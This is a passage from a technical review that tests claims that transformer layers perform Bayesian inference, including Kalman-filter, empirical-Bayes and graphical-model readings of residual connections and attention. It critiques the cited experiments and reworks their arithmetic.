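Here nᵢ is the effective number of contributing positions, which is 1 if a single position has all the weight and 10 if ten share it equally. The extra terms 1/dₖ and 1 come from a weak prior that keeps the variance above zero. With dₖ = 64, two equally weighted positions with values 1 and 3 give a precision of about 3, while values of 1.8 and 2.2 give about 54. Agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because two positions also agree if both copied the same mistake from an earlier token.

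The update, for each component, is

Kᵢ = ρᵢ / (λᵢ + ρᵢ)

h'ᵢ = hᵢ + Kᵢeᵢ

λ'ᵢ = λᵢ + ρᵢ

The feed-forward sublayer then changes the state as usual, and the precision becomes

λ''ᵢ = 1 / [(1 + Jᵢ)²/λ'ᵢ + Q]

where Jᵢ is the derivative of a component of the feed-forward output with respect to the same component of its input, and Q is a learned process noise. If Jᵢ = 1, this step doubles any error in the component, so the variance quadruples.

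### Addition without subtraction

A Kalman filter adds K(z − h), where z is the measurement. This update adds Ke instead, and nothing in attention explicitly subtracts h. If attention returned the measurement itself in the example above, the layer would compute 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5 instead of 3. If the measurement were 2, equal to the prior, the layer would still move the estimate to 2.5. The mapping works only if e already represents the difference z − h, although Long and colleagues introduce it as an estimate of the state.

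A transformer could learn to produce such a difference. One head could write the value of a relevant earlier token, while another attends to the current position and writes that position's value with a negative sign. The subtraction would still be imperfect. Attention receives the normalised vector while the residual connection carries the original, so a fixed matrix would remove a smaller fraction of a longer vector. We can't tell from the form of the layer whether trained heads do this, so it has to be tested on trained models.

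The missing subtraction also changes what a gain of 1 does. In a Kalman filter, K = 1 gives h + (z − h) = z, so the measurement replaces the prior completely. Long and colleagues describe the ordinary residual connection as having K = 1, but h + e keeps all of h. If e were z − h, each attention sublayer would replace the whole stream, and the token's embedding would survive only if the measurement happened to contain it. An ordinary network could also have any constant gain, such as 1/4, without showing it in the addition, because the learned matrix that produces e can include that factor.

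The layer proposed by Long and colleagues reduces to an ordinary one only in the limit where the measurement is infinitely more precise than the prior, so that the gain approaches 1. They also state that the layer becomes ordinary if all precisions equal 1 and there is no process noise. Equal precisions do cancel, leaving the attention weights unchanged, but the paper's own formula then gives a gain of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the first update raises the precision to 2. Elsewhere the paper gives the correct condition, that the gain reaches 1 when the estimated variance of the measurement falls to zero.

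Adding precisions also assumes that the errors are independent. A sensor takes a new reading at each step, but every layer of a transformer attends to the same tokens, through vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Starting from a precision of 3, ten attention sublayers with measurements of precision 1 would bring the total to 13, even if the last nine added no new information. Long and colleagues recognise that precision would accumulate across layers until the gain fell to zero and the model stopped updating. Their learned process noise prevents this, but it doesn't identify which evidence the network has already counted.

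### Experiments with tracked precision

Most of their experiments concern recommendation, where the tokens are items a user has bought or watched and the task is to predict the next one. They put the new layer into three existing recommenders and trained each 20 times on each of six datasets of films and Amazon products. The networks were small, with two layers and 64 components per token. The hit rate, the share of test cases in which the right item ranked in the top ten, rose in 17 of the 18 combinations of recommender and dataset, by 1.0 to 15.1 per cent in relative terms. The largest gain was from 9.5 to 10.9 per cent.

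One of the recommenders, HSTU, normally has no feed-forward sublayer, but the modified version added one. As a control, Long and colleagues compared the modified version with an HSTU that had an ordinary feed-forward sublayer. The version with tracked precision still did better on five of the six datasets, by 3.3 to 19.1 per cent.

The benefit was greatest for rare items. On Amazon sports products, the hit rate of the recommender SASRec rose by 14.5 per cent for the rarest fifth of items and by 0.4 per cent for the most popular fifth. Long and colleagues treat this pattern as a distinctive sign of precision tracking. However, they set each item's initial precision partly from its frequency in the data, and the ordinary recommenders did not receive item frequencies. A comparison with an ordinary network given the same frequencies would show how much of the benefit comes from the filter equations.

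Gain and precision values from the trained sports model complicate the filter account. The gain was lower for rare items than for popular ones, about 0.77 against 0.85, so rare items took in less from attention. Rare items also reached the second layer with higher precision, about 16 against 10, although they had started with lower precision. Combining a less precise prior with a less precise measurement can't give a higher total precision, so by the paper's formulas the feed-forward step must have reversed the order. Long and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the feed-forward sublayer, and that precision tracking acts as a regulariser during training. This may be a good reason to use the design, but it only weakly supports the idea that attention works as a measurement.

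They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In some conditions they replaced a share of the words in the training answers with wrong ones. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their design and with focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over 20 runs on 10,570 clean test questions.

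| Answer words replaced | Ordinary fine-tuning | Bayesian Filtering Transformer | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.331 | 0.359 | 0.309 |
| 10% | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.290 |
| 20% | 0.293 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| 30% | 0.280 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| 40% | 0.284 | 0.299 | 0.293 |

The largest gain came with clean labels, where there were no wrong words to discount. As noise rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning grew, but focal loss did about as well. The design's overall advantage over focal loss came almost entirely from the clean condition.

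To test distracting documents, they gave the model one passage with the answer and 4, 9, 14 or 19 retrieved passages without it. With 4 distractors, F1 rose from 0.232 to 0.256, and with 19 it rose from 0.072 to 0.075. The improvement was statistically significant only when they pooled all four conditions. It was largest with the fewest distractors, whereas Long and colleagues expect precision tracking to help most where the signal is weakest.

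Results like these show that the added computation, or something that came with it, helps the modified network, but not that an ordinary transformer performs the same computation. If anything, they are mild evidence against that, because a network that already tracked precision well would gain less from equations that track it explicitly.

Long and colleagues also ran a more direct check on a released language model with 1 billion parameters and gated attention, a design by Qiu and colleagues (2025). A learned gate multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so it could in principle act as a gain. As the text grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the precision they calculated from the model's deep attention layers rose by 28 per cent, while the average gate value rose only from 0.277 to 0.304, well within its normal spread. They concluded that the gate doesn't respond to a signal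 present in the model's attention. But the gains they calculated for late layers were between 0.6 and 0.85. In that range, if the prior precision is fixed, a 28 per cent rise in measurement precision would raise the gain by only 0.03 to 0.06. The gate's rise of 0.027 is close to that, so the test can't establish whether the gate tracks precision.

### Filters that run along the text

In the mapping above, each layer is a time step. Token order is a more natural time axis, and attention can approximate a Kalman filter along it. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, consider a hidden state that evolves linearly, with one noisy measurement per step. For any chosen distance, they construct a transformer with one attention block whose estimates stay within that distance of the Kalman filter's at every time step.

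Goel and Bartlett set the attention matrices by hand from the known dynamics and gain, so the matrices already contain the filter's arithmetic, including the subtraction. Each token has to contain a previous estimate, a measurement, and products of their components. The feed-forward block does nothing, and the formula has no residual addition. If attention can use only the latest token, the construction is exactly a Kalman filter, which shows how little the softmax contributes. They prove what attention can represent but leave open what a transformer learns from data.

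Racioppo (2026), in *Robust Filter Attention*, designs an attention layer around a filtering problem. Each token is a noisy measurement of a hidden state that moves as the text proceeds. To estimate the state at the current position, the layer carries every earlier measurement forward using learned dynamics, a combination of rotation and decay. After a distance Δ, the measurement has variance

Σ(Δ) = σ²(1 − e^(−2μΔ)) + η²e^(−2μΔ) + γ²

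The constant μ is the rate of decay, σ² is the long-run variance from the state's random movement, η² is the original measurement noise and γ² is a noise floor. Each head has its own values. Distant tokens are less reliable than near ones if σ² is larger than η², and more reliable if it is smaller. The attention weight also falls the more a measurement differs from the current token. A reading of 60 would therefore lose influence, unlike in the one-dimensional filter above.

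Racioppo treats each layer as one step in an iterative solution of the same estimation problem, with the residual stream holding the latest approximation. The residual connection does not carry a prior belief here, because the current state has a flat prior, which has zero precision. On this account, attending to the same tokens in every layer is not double counting, because each layer improves the solution without treating the tokens as new data. The derivation suggests adding only the difference between the new estimate and the current value. Racioppo's trained models use ordinary addition for simplicity, since the omitted term is a linear function of the current token.

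The double counting occurs within a layer. When two distant measurements are carried forward over the same stretch of text, both include the state's random movement there, so their errors are correlated. Racioppo treats them as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose 100 measurements each have an error variance of 2, half of it shared by all. Their average has a variance of 1 + 1/100 and a precision of 0.99, but assuming independence gives a precision of 50. The average is still unbiased if the weights are fixed, but it is less efficient than it could be, and the assumption overstates its precision more as the text gets longer.

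Racioppo trained six-layer language models with about 19 million parameters on Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens. At that length, Robust Filter Attention had a perplexity of 28.01, almost the same as RoPE's 27.93. At 4,096 tokens, its perplexity was 38.46 and RoPE's was 202.36. A version that tied each head's decay to its rotation frequency reached 37.19. Removing the distance-dependent precision from that version raised its perplexity to 62.83, so the modelled uncertainty does contribute to the result. ALiBi had the lowest perplexity of these at 4,096 tokens, with 26.30. Racioppo attributes this to the overcounting, because the filter's penalty levels off with distance and lets the combined weight of distant tokens grow with their number, while ALiBi's penalty keeps growing.

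Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, replace softmax attention with an exact Kalman filter that runs from token to token. The design builds on linear attention, which omits the softmax and compresses the past into a memory of fixed size by adding up products of keys and values. In the simplest case, one memory cell holds an estimate μ with precision λ. When a token with key k and value v arrives, the cell becomes

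λ' = λ/(a² + pλ) + k²Λ

μ' = aμ + (kΛ/λ')(v − kaμ)

where a is the decay, p the process noise and Λ the precision of the value. With a = k = 1 and p = 0, the numbers from the opening example give λ' = 4 and μ' = 2 + ¼(6 − 2) = 3. The bracket contains the subtraction that ordinary attention lacks. Plain linear attention also lacks it, so storing the same key and value twice doubles the entry, whereas the filter leaves an entry unchanged if it already predicts the value.

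In one ablation of Kalman Linear Attention, setting the filter's process noise to zero lowered accuracy by 14.9 percentage points on a task of copying selected tokens and by 12.1 on a compression task, but hardly changed it on memorisation and exact recall. In language models with 180 million parameters, Kalman Linear Attention averaged 42.8 per cent on eight standard tests, against 42.2 for a comparable transformer. A transformer in which it replaced only the last attention layer averaged 45.0.

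In this design, the prior is a memory passed from token to token. The blocks still have residual connections, but Shaj and colleagues pass only the posterior mean from one block to the next and drop the precision. A language model can therefore contain a real Kalman filter whose prior is not the residual connection.

### The context as the prior

The roles can also be reversed, with the context as the prior and the skip connection as the carrier of the observation. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, presented this reading at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Empirical Bayes means estimating the prior from the data themselves. In their task, each token is a clean vector plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and the clean vectors are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The network has to recover them. In the earlier denoising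 study by Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, the context consisted of clean examples, so one attention layer was enough. Here the network must first clean up the context, in a series of layers that each compute

zᵢ' = zᵢ + η(Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ − zᵢ)

The weights aᵢⱼ come from a Gaussian kernel, and η is a step size between 0 and 1. Each vector moves part of the way towards the average of its neighbours. After a suitable number of layers the vectors approximate the clean distribution, but with too many they collapse together. A final attention step then uses the original noisy token x̃ᵢ, which a long skip connection has carried past all these layers, as its query:

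x̂ᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼzⱼ, with bᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖x̃ᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is Bayes' rule with the refined vectors as equally probable hypotheses and the exponential as the likelihood of the noisy token. Suppose half the refined vectors are at −1 and half at 1, the noisy token is 0.5, and σ² = 1/2. The likelihood favours 1 by e², about 7.4 to 1, and the posterior mean is 0.76, with an expected squared error of 0.42. If the network had kept only a refined token that had moved all the way to 1, the expected squared error would be 0.48. The skip connection preserves the information about how uncertain the token was.

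In simulations with up to 5,000 tokens from a distribution with two clusters, the error approached the Bayes-optimal value as the context grew longer and the network deeper. Refining the context helped most when a noisy token could plausibly belong to either cluster. These networks had one attention head with fixed weights, no feed-forward sublayer and no LayerNorm. They also had a separate long skip connection, which an ordinary transformer lacks because its residual stream mixes the original embedding with everything the layers have added. Smart and colleagues conjecture that the account extends to trained transformers with several heads.

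When both sources are Gaussian, the result is the same whichever one we call the prior. In the opening example, we can instead take 6 as the prior, with precision 1, and 2 as the measurement, with precision 3. The gain is then 3/4, and 6 + ¾(2 − 6) is again 3. A network that combined the two numbers perfectly would give the same output under either description.

The filter reading treats the context tokens as repeated measurements of one hidden quantity, while the empirical Bayes reading treats them as separate draws from a shared distribution. Suppose a context has 100 clean tokens, half at −1 and half at 1, and the current token is again 0.5 with noise variance 1/2. If the context tokens are equally relevant measurements of the same quantity, their average is 0 with a precision of about 100. The current token has a precision of 2, so the estimate is about 0.01. If the context tokens are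 separate draws, the estimate is 0.76. Doubling the number of context tokens in the same proportions would bring the filter's estimate closer to 0 and leave the empirical Bayes estimate unchanged.

Correct outputs from ordinary transformers trained on both kinds of data would not show how the models computed them. To learn that, an experimenter would have to find the internal quantity that represents precision, change it while keeping the two estimates fixed, and check whether the estimates' relative influence changes as the gain formula predicts. In a language model, the experimenter would first have to specify what hidden quantity the residual stream is supposed to estimate, which Long and colleagues call a latent state without saying what it is a state of.

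## Transformer layers derived from graphical models

In the filter reading, researchers start with a finished layer and assign a role to each part. Others start with a probability model, derive an algorithm that performs inference in it, and compare the algorithm's steps with a transformer layer. If the residual connection is a prior, something like it should appear in these algorithms without anyone deliberately adding it.

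Most of the derivations use graphical models, which describe the joint probability of many variables as a product of factors, each involving only a few of the variables. In a model of grammar, one factor might score how well the label "noun" suits a word, and another how well two labels suit a pair of connected words. Exact inference can require summing over every combination of values, and 20 words with ten possible labels each have 10²⁰ combinations. Iterative methods avoid this sum by keeping an approximate probability distribution for each variable and repeatedly updating it from the current distributions for the others. If every step is differentiable, a programmer can implement each round of updates as a neural network layer and train the factors by gradient descent.

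### Mean-field inference in a model of grammar

*Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) begins with a conditional random field, a graphical model of hidden variables given an observed input. Each word has a hidden label and a grammatical head, another word that it depends on. A matrix S scores how well each label suits each word, and a matrix T scores how well the labels of a word and its head go together. The paper uses mean-field inference, which treats the hidden variables as independent and updates each variable's distribution using the average effect of the others.

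Let pᵢ be the vector of current label probabilities for word i. The probability that word j is its head is

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(pᵢᵀ T pⱼ / λ)

where λ is a scaling constant. If T is a product UVᵀ, the score is the dot product of a query Uᵀpᵢ and a key Vᵀpⱼ, so these probabilities have the form of attention weights. The labels then change to

pᵢ' = softmax(Sᵢ + mᵢ), with mᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ T pⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ Tᵀ pⱼ

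where Sᵢ holds the label scores for word i. Several head variables per word, each with its own T, give several attention heads.

The sum with aᵢⱼ is ordinary attention. The sum with aⱼᵢ carries information back to word i from the words that have it as their head. Wu and Tu merge the two by assuming that T is symmetric. This makes the scores symmetric, but softmax divides each row by its own total, so aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ can still differ. For example, if three words have a score of 1 between the first two and 0 for the other pairs, the weight from the first word to the third is 0.27, and the weight from the third to the first is 0.5. Exact mean-field updates therefore need the second sum as well, which a standard layer lacks and a causal mask would block.

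This update has Sᵢ where a transformer has its residual connection. Sᵢ depends only on the word, like an embedding, and its softmax is the belief about the label before any context, so it's a prior in a fairly strict sense. In the first round, both designs add a message to the word's own vector. In later rounds, mean-field inference discards the previous message and adds the new one to the original Sᵢ, while a transformer adds the new one to a stream that still contains all the earlier messages. Tu calls the mean-field version "input injection" in *Probabilistic Transformer*, a set of slides on the same model.

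Suppose a word on its own gives log-odds of 1 in favor of one of two labels, and its context contributes 0.5 in every round. After ten rounds, mean-field inference gives log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. Ten residual additions would give log-odds of 6, or a probability of 0.998, because they count the same context ten times. A transformer could still reproduce the mean-field update if each layer added only the change in the context's contribution since the previous layer. The layers would have to learn to do this, because residual addition alone doesn't guarantee it.

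The model also has a softmax where a transformer has LayerNorm, uses the same matrices in every round, and has no feed-forward sublayer. It must use one matrix for both keys and values, and Wu and Tu warn that doing this in an ordinary transformer can lower its performance. Their model was worse than a transformer at filling in masked words, with a perplexity of 62.9 against 58.4 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, and 123.2 against 101.9 on a larger news corpus. It was slightly better at recognising names, with an F1 score of 75.5 against 74.0, and for most tasks it had between a fifth and a half as many parameters. It fell behind when trained on more than 100,000 sentences, which Wu and Tu tentatively attribute to the missing feed-forward sublayer. The two designs differ in too many ways for these results to show whether re-injecting the input or accumulating messages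 works better.

Chang and Mehta (2025), in *What can we learn from signals and systems in a transformer?*, also treat depth as repeated inference. They assume that text comes from a hidden process, and read each layer's output as a stand-in for the probabilities of that process's states. Successive layers then approach a fixed point, a set of values that the layer leaves unchanged. They write the layer without a residual term and move the remaining operations to an appendix because they consider them not especially relevant to the probability model. But the residual term changes what a fixed point is, because a residual layer leaves its input unchanged only if everything it adds sums to zero, while the mean-field update can reach a fixed point with messages that are still large.

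Their evidence comes from a single prompt. They converted the output of every layer of a 20-layer language model into next-token probabilities, which came steadily closer to the final layer's probabilities. Residual connections make some of this convergence likely anyway, since each layer's output includes the previous layer's output.

### Laplacian eigenmaps and the subtracted identity

Laplacian eigenmaps is a method for representing data with fewer dimensions while keeping similar items close together. It starts from a graph that links similar items. Ravuri and Lawrence (2025), in *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps*, use a probabilistic version and let attention weights supply the links. With X as the matrix of token vectors and A as the attention matrix, one gradient step on the part of the objective that keeps linked tokens together is

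X' = X + 2η(A − I)X

where I is the identity matrix and η the step size. For a single token this reads

xᵢ' = xᵢ + 2η(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

In this derivation, the residual connection is the starting point of an optimisation step, and the step also includes a subtraction that ordinary attention lacks. LayerNorm is then a projection that returns each vector to a sphere of allowed values. The formula again requires symmetric attention weights. If the weights are not symmetric, the gradient also contains the transpose of A, which adds the same backward messages as in the mean-field model.

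In the derivation, the subtraction in A − I has the same effect as taking a larger step with ordinary attention. The update equals (1 − 2η)xᵢ plus 2η times the attention average, and the LayerNorm that follows discards the overall length. With 2η = 0.8, for example, the result points in the same direction as xᵢ plus four times the average. This equivalence depends on the derivation's assumption of a single head with very simple weight matrices, as a network might have before training. Once a network has learned its value matrices, A − I makes each head subtract the token's own value vector, which changes more than the step size.

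Ravuri and Lawrence trained small networks with A replaced by A − I. Validation loss fell for a language model of Shakespeare's plays, and accuracy rose from about 26 per cent for a classifier of 16-by-16-pixel images. They plot both gains but don't state their size. They also compared one run of a GPT-2 model with about 125 million parameters with the change and one without, and the changed model reached a given training loss slightly sooner. As with tracked precision, showing that a modification helps gives little evidence about unmodified transformers. The derivation also covers only a network at initialisation.

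### Belief propagation and a rewritten belief

In belief propagation, variables that share a factor send each other messages. The method is exact on a graph without loops, because the messages reaching a variable come from separate branches and so count as independent evidence. In a loop, evidence can return to its source and be treated as new. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* reports average errors below 0.004 in tests of the algorithm on 500 small random graphs with loops, so loops need not cause large errors.

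The paper gives each variable or factor a token and sets the weights by hand. Two attention heads copy the beliefs of two neighbours into reserved components of the residual stream. The feed-forward sublayer adds their log-odds and replaces the old belief with the result. The residual stream is thus a workspace that holds the prior along with other numbers. But a residual connection adds to the old value instead of replacing it, so if the old and new beliefs were both 0.7, it would store 1.4. In an ordinary transformer, the sublayer would therefore have to output the difference between the new belief and the old.

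Adding the log-odds of two beliefs is correct only if the prior is even. In the earlier pile, one page in five comes from a contract, so the prior odds are 1:4. If a page has two independent clues, each eight times as likely on a contract page, either clue alone gives odds of 2:1. Together they give 1/4 × 8 × 8, or 16:1, but adding the log-odds of the two beliefs gives only 4:1, because it counts the prior twice.

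The formula also requires the beliefs to concern the same statement. In the paper's example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8 and Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. If dating requires both and the two are independent, the probability can't exceed 0.32. Belief propagation normally turns a neighbour's belief into evidence about the receiving variable by passing it through the factor that connects the two variables, but the formula omits this step.

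The paper's broadest theorem covers every transformer with sigmoid feed-forward sublayers, whatever its weights. The paper defines a graph from the weights so that a forward pass is a round of weighted belief propagation on that graph. In the paper's words, "the proof is definitional". The weights can even be random, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a network that has learned to infer from one that hasn't.

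### Depth as a hierarchy of conditional priors

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, treat the token vectors themselves as random. Their model of a single attention layer is

xₜ = μₜ(x) + εₜ

where μₜ is the attention-weighted average of the values at earlier positions and εₜ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². There is no residual connection. The context predicts the token's whole vector, which affects the prediction only through its query.

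That dependence adds a term to the probability density. In one dimension, let Varₜ be the weighted variance of the attended values and a the product of the query and key weights. A small change in xₜ also shifts the attention weights, so the prediction error xₜ − μₜ changes at the rate 1 − a·Varₜ. The log density is then

−(xₜ − μₜ)²/2σ² + log|1 − a·Varₜ| + constant

If a is positive, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the variance approaches 1/a, so the model gives such configurations almost no probability. If a is negative, the term favours larger variance. The tokens closest to the boundary at 1/a are the "support tokens" of the title.

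For a deep network, the group models each layer's vectors as Gaussian, with the mean given by an ordinary transformer block applied to the layer below. The block includes residual connections, so the old state contributes to the mean. "Prior" here means a distribution over the next layer's activations, and nothing is observed between layers that would update it to a posterior. Adding noise to any layered network would produce the same hierarchy, with or without residual connections. The extra log term also vanishes in these layers, because their attention weights come from the layer below and don't depend on the vector being generated.

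To use the term in training, the group therefore attached a separate attention module to the embeddings and added the module's log term to the loss as a penalty. They trained a two-layer character-level model on Wikipedia text and then added noise to its embeddings.

| Training | Bits per character, clean | With noise of standard deviation 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 2.168 | 5.802 | 2.68 |
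| With the penalty | 2.198 | 5.634 | 2.56 |

The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean text and helped under noise. At a noise level of 0.3, the best penalty weight, 0.05, gave 5.040 bits, although guessing uniformly among the 115 characters would need only 6.85. A weight of 0.005 gave 5.047 bits, and the weights between these two did worse. Each setting was trained only once, so the optimum could easily be due to chance. The noise also had a fixed size, so a model with larger embeddings would resist it better, and the penalty can reward larger embeddings when a is negative. The experiment supports the penalty as a mild regulariser but provides little evidence for the hierarchy of priors.

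### A proof that assumes Bayes' rule

Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, offers a formal proof, dated June 2026, that a transformer performs exact Bayesian inference under one substantive condition. The setting has a prior π(θ) over a hidden variable, a likelihood ℓ(x | θ) and an update u(θ | x), which turns an observation into a distribution over θ. For discrete variables, the condition is

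P(x) u(θ | x) = π(θ) ℓ(x | θ)

where P(x) is the overall probability of the observation. Dividing both sides by P(x) gives Bayes' rule. Yang proves this for much more general spaces, where the division takes more care, but the assumption still contains the conclusion.

The transformer plays a small part in Yang's theorem. In Yang's definitions, the query, key, value, attention and feed-forward steps together make up the likelihood, which runs from the hidden variable to the block's output. The update is a separate object that runs in the opposite direction. The definitions don't build it from the network's components, so a forward pass need not compute it. Yang represents the residual connection by storing the input alongside the attention result, so that later steps can use both. A real layer stores only their sum, from which it generally can't recover the two parts. The theorem holds at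 any depth because it assumes the condition for the whole stack.

Applying the theorem to a trained model requires specifying θ, identifying the internal quantity that acts as u, and showing that the learned weights satisfy the equation. Yang leaves open the last step and whether ordinary training leads to such weights. For discrete variables, the total difference between the two sides of the equation equals the average difference between u and the true posterior, so checking that the equation holds takes the same work as checking directly that u is the true posterior.

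### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A construction that specifies weights for belief propagation proves that attention and feed-forward sublayers can carry out the algorithm. Whether training finds such weights is a separate question. The answer depends on the path that gradient descent takes from random starting values on a finite sample of data. That path depends on the loss, the data and the optimiser, none of which appear in the construction.

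Training also optimizes only the predictions, and many different weights can produce the same ones. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves all attention scores unchanged. A hand-built solution is therefore best used as a guide to what to look for in a trained network.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* reports one experiment of this kind. A network with about 5,000 parameters and random initial weights was trained on 18,000 random graphs, each with two variables and one factor. On 2,000 new graphs, its average error was 0.00075. Gradient descent can evidently find the right function for this small problem. But the network used ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, while the exact construction needs sigmoids. The paper acknowledges that such a network's internal quantities need not match those of belief propagation.

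Wu and Tu avoid part of the problem by building mean-field inference into the network, so that training determines only the factors. Training still favors factors that help with the task, and the grammatical links that their trained models inferred only partly matched human intuition. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* studies ordinary attention layers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends only on the one before. It reports evidence that this training produces a parallel and partial form of Bayesian updating, shaped by what the architecture can compute.

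## Small transformers tested against exact posteriors

In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Agarwal and colleagues tested what transformers learn through ordinary training. They built several tasks with known exact posteriors, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each sequence follows a newly drawn rule, and there are far too many possible rules to memorise, so a network can predict well only by using the sequence itself.

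### The tasks and the error measure

The bijection task is the one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs mentioned earlier. The network receives input–output pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. At the start there are 20! possible mappings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, all equally probable. After m pairs, (20 − m)! of them remain, and (19 − m)! of those send the next input to any particular unused output. That output therefore has probability

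(19 − m)! / (20 − m)! = 1 / (20 − m)

and the m used outputs have probability zero. Entropy, the average of −log₂ p over a distribution, measures its uncertainty in bits. Here it is log₂(20 − m), which gives 4.32 bits before the first pair, 3.32 bits after ten pairs and 1 bit after eighteen.

The second task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five visible symbols. At each step the state changes at random according to a transition matrix T, and the new state emits a symbol according to an emission matrix E. Both matrices are new in every sequence, and a ten-token header encodes them. After each symbol oₜ, the network has to give the probability of each current state. The exact answer comes from the forward algorithm:

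pₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ_s' T(s | s') pₜ₋₁(s')

Suppose there are only two states, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each state persists with probability 0.9. Before the next symbol, the probability of the first state falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next symbol has probability 0.3 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the first state to 0.59.

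Later versions of the paper add two tasks. In one, the network infers a regression function from examples, and in the other it recalls which item appeared with a given cue earlier in the sequence.

The main error measure on the first two tasks is the absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the exact entropy, averaged over positions. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections. For hidden Markov models, a nine-layer transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. The error grew smoothly past the training length. Five networks with different random seeds behaved almost identically, and renaming the hidden states made no difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a step it could repeat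 rather than a calculation specific to 20 symbols.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The revised version also gives the bijection error as 0.007 bits and the hidden Markov error as 0.049 bits, the latter about 650 times the smaller figure reported for the same error. The paper puts the hidden Markov network at 2.68 million parameters, but the dimensions it lists (nine layers, 256 components per token and 1,024 in the feed-forward sublayer) imply about 7 million. All the transformer's errors are small compared with the uncertainty it had to track, so the basic result holds, but comparisons between architectures depend on which figures are right.

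### Comparison with Mamba, LSTMs and MLPs

Mamba is a recurrent design that compresses the past into a state of fixed size and lets each token influence what the state keeps. In one comparison on hidden Markov models, its error was 0.024 bits, against 0.049 for the transformer and 0.416 for the LSTM. The group's papers also give Mamba's error as 0.027 and 0.031 in other passages. Mamba's error of 0.024 is about half the transformer's if the transformer's true error is 0.049, but about 300 times as large if it is 0.000075. On the recall task, the transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy, Mamba reached 97.8 per cent after two and a half times as many training epochs, and the LSTM stayed at chance, 0.5 per cent.

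Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two but is weak at lookup, and the LSTM can only accumulate evidence. They used standard training and note that a better initialisation might narrow the gaps.

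The LSTM's success on bijections, with an error of 0.009 bits, fits this explanation. To predict the next output, a network needs to record only which outputs have been used, which takes 20 yes-or-no entries, and not their order or the inputs they belonged to. The first version of the paper compared transformers only with MLPs, which are plain feed-forward networks, and concluded from the MLPs' failure that attention was "architecturally necessary" for this kind of inference. The LSTM result refutes that claim for bijections.

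The MLP's bijection error of 1.85 bits is also puzzling, because a predictor that always gave all 20 outputs equal probability would have an error of only about 1.1 bits on the task as described. Repeated inputs could explain the difference, since the exact entropy drops to zero when an input recurs. The task description rules out repeats, but in the commentary on individual test sequences, entropy collapses when an earlier input reappears. If inputs did recur, the LSTM could not have relied only on a list of used outputs and must also have remembered some of the pairings.

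### A division of labour inside the network

According to Agarwal and colleagues, an attention head in the first layer sets up a frame of hypotheses, attention in later layers routes information within that frame, the feed-forward sublayers do most of the numerical updating, and the residual stream holds the resulting belief. They do not identify the attention weights with the posterior.

In the bijection task, a model could forecast correctly even if a head's attention weights fell entirely on outputs that the posterior excludes. After ten pairs, the head could give a weight of 1/10 to each of the ten used outputs, so that its average contains a record of them. If later computation turns this record into strongly negative logits for those outputs, softmax leaves the correct probability of 1/10 for each of the other ten.

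The evidence for the first-layer head is that deleting it damaged the predictions far more than deleting any other head. However, an early head can be indispensable for many reasons, because every later layer depends on the first. The keys of different input tokens in that layer are also nearly at right angles, which would let the network address each token separately. But their average cosine similarity was 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.08 for random vectors, so they are only slightly closer to right angles than chance would make them.

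As evidence of routing, the researchers cite queries that match a narrower set of keys in deeper layers, and a hidden Markov network trained with attention switched off in its top two layers. This network's error was still small at 20 symbols (0.0016 bits), but at 50 symbols it reached 1.79 bits, which is close to useless when the maximum entropy for five states is 2.32 bits. Late attention evidently helps the calculation extend to longer sequences. Deleting any whole layer from the trained bijection network raised the error more than tenfold, but each layer contains both attention and a feed-forward sublayer, so this doesn't separate their roles.

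The claim about feed-forward sublayers rests on linear probes. The researchers fitted a probe to predict the exact entropy from the residual stream just before a sublayer, then applied the same probe just after it. Feed-forward sublayers reduced the probe's error the most, though the figure's caption first gives improvements a negative sign and then a positive one. The probe predicts only the entropy, so it can't show that the sublayer updated the probabilities of individual hypotheses. It also misses anything the sublayer writes in a direction the probe doesn't read.

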